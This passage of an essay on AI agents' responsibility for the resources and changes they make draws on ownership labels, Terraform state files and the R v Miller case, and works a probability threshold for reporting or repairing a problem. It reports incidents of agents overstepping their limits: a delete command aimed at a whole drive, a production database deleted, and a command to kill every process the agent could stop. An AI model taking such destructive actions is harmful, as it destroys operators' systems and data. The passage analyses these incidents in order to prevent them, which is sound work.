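- **Expiry times** limit how long a resource lasts. If an agent creates a test machine that expires after 24 hours, the machine disappears even if no later session remembers it. The danger is that somebody else may have started to use it in the meantime.
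- **Declared state files** list the resources that a tool manages. Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud systems, compares this list with a description of what should exist, then creates, changes or deletes resources to match.

The harness or the cloud service should write these marks, because an agent might forget them or use the wrong identifier. It should also refuse to delete anything without a matching mark. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user says they told an agent to delete the working folders "created in this session" and the agent's delete command targeted the whole C: drive. The report is unconfirmed, but a harness that checked each path against a list of folders from that session would have blocked such a command.

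Marks also need to be precise enough to separate one project from another. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a case involving Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the education site DataTalks.Club. He was using Claude Code to build a new website on infrastructure that the site's course platform also used. The agent created duplicate resources by mistake, tried to delete them, and then deleted the platform's production database. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within a day. The agent was right to try to remove the duplicates, since it had made them, but it deleted more than those. A state file that listed both projects' resources together would not prevent this, because Terraform would treat every listed resource as one it could delete.

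Running programs need an owner too. On his blog, the software developer Schmalbach describes an agent that tried to clear some stuck file searches with a command that kills every process the agent has permission to stop. The command killed nothing, but he points out that what it can stop depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that shares a user account with unrelated services could stop those too. If each run has its own account, the same command can stop only that run's processes.

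Recording an owner also helps after a mistake. Boston University's *Process Reaper and Policy Enforcement* (2024) describes programs on its shared computing cluster that stop jobs which use more resources than they requested. The programs email the owner of each job they stop, so someone who can tell whether the job mattered finds out immediately.

### What ownership marks miss

Marks work best for whole objects with one creator. They don't show who changed the connection limit, edited two lines of a shared file, or updated a customer's address.

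Kubernetes can record which program last set each field of an object, and Git can show who last changed each line of a file. But if an engineer changes the same line after the agent, the latest record shows only the engineer, and the agent has to search the history to find its own change.

An agent can't label an object it has deleted or an email it has already sent, so it needs its action log for those actions. Ownership is also weak evidence about effects. A label can show that the agent created a machine, but not that the machine's traffic caused a failure elsewhere.

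### The smoker who went back to sleep

*A Comment on R. v. Miller* (Ziff, 1984) describes an English case in which a person caused a danger without knowing it and found out later. Miller was squatting in an empty house and fell asleep while smoking in bed. He woke to find the mattress smoldering, moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The fire spread through the house, and a jury convicted him of arson.

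Miller appealed, and in 1983 the case reached the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. A crime normally requires a guilty act and a guilty state of mind at the same time, but Miller was asleep when he set the mattress on fire, and once he was awake, he did nothing.

The Court of Appeal had treated everything from lying down with the cigarette to leaving the room as one continuous act. The House of Lords also upheld the conviction, but preferred to say that Miller became responsible for dealing with the fire once he realized what he had done. In the leading judgment, Lord Diplock said it did not matter when a person realized they had created the risk, as long as they could still prevent or reduce the damage. ICLR's *R v Miller* cites an entry on this duty in the 2025 edition of a standard criminal law handbook.

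Ziff notes that the duty requires only reasonable steps, not a guarantee that no further damage occurs. Miller told the police that he had nothing to put the fire out with, but Lord Diplock's judgment includes calling the fire brigade among the steps a person can take. Ziff compares a 1910 case in which a farmer's trap accidentally caught a dog and the farmer took two hours to get it released. The judges held that he had to act once he knew, but one of them treated whether he had done enough as a question of degree, and nobody required him to risk being bitten.

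This reasoning fits an agent quite well, although an agent can't be guilty of arson. Even if the first agent couldn't have foreseen the trouble, a later session that learns the limit is making orders fail should raise the limit if it can do so safely, or else call an engineer.

Miller had little doubt about who had started the fire, because he woke up on the burning mattress. The case therefore doesn't settle how sure someone must be before the duty begins. The threshold rule suggests the duty to call for help should begin at a much lower probability than the duty to repair.

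The operator could also have agents report any serious danger they find, whoever caused it. Attribution would then matter mainly for deciding who may undo a change. Elliott (2010), in *Liability for Manslaughter by Omission*, similarly argues that courts should stop requiring a separate duty to act in such manslaughter cases.

### If the agent kept no records

If the operator turned off the action log, the 09:00 session can't find out whether an earlier session lowered the limit. It is debatable whether the agent should then count as not knowing.

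The argument for letting the morning session say it does not know starts from Miller, whose responsibility began when he became aware of what he had done. The session can't recover a missing record by trying harder. If every agent without a record had to assume responsibility, all three agents that use the account `ops_shared` might claim the same change, and each might undo something an engineer had done. The operator may also have had a good reason to keep no log, such as a promise to a customer not to store their data.

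If missing records were an excuse, an operator could avoid responsibility by choosing not to keep any. Hu and colleagues therefore judge each party by what a reasonably informed actor in its role should have anticipated, so that nobody benefits from incomplete documentation. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request.

Courts have changed their answer to a related question in criminal law, whether a person can be reckless without being aware of a risk. *Regina v Miller*, a summary of the case, says that Miller was reckless in doing nothing about the fire. At that time, a person could be reckless by giving no thought to an obvious risk. In 2003, in *R v G*, the House of Lords abandoned that test for criminal damage and required that the person had been aware of the risk.

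The two answers are compatible if one applies to the agent and the other to the operator. The agent should use an honest estimate of p, because pretending to know more would lead to bad repairs. The operator should bear the consequences of the missing log, because it could have kept one.

If the agent doesn't know who set the limit, and all eight users of `ops_shared` are equally likely to have done it, p is 1/8, or 0.125, rather than zero. That is high enough for the agent to report the problem but too low for it to raise the limit, even when the loss from a mistake would be only 20. The agent could be nearly certain that the change was its own if it had the 14:02 entry, but otherwise it has to ask the other seven users.
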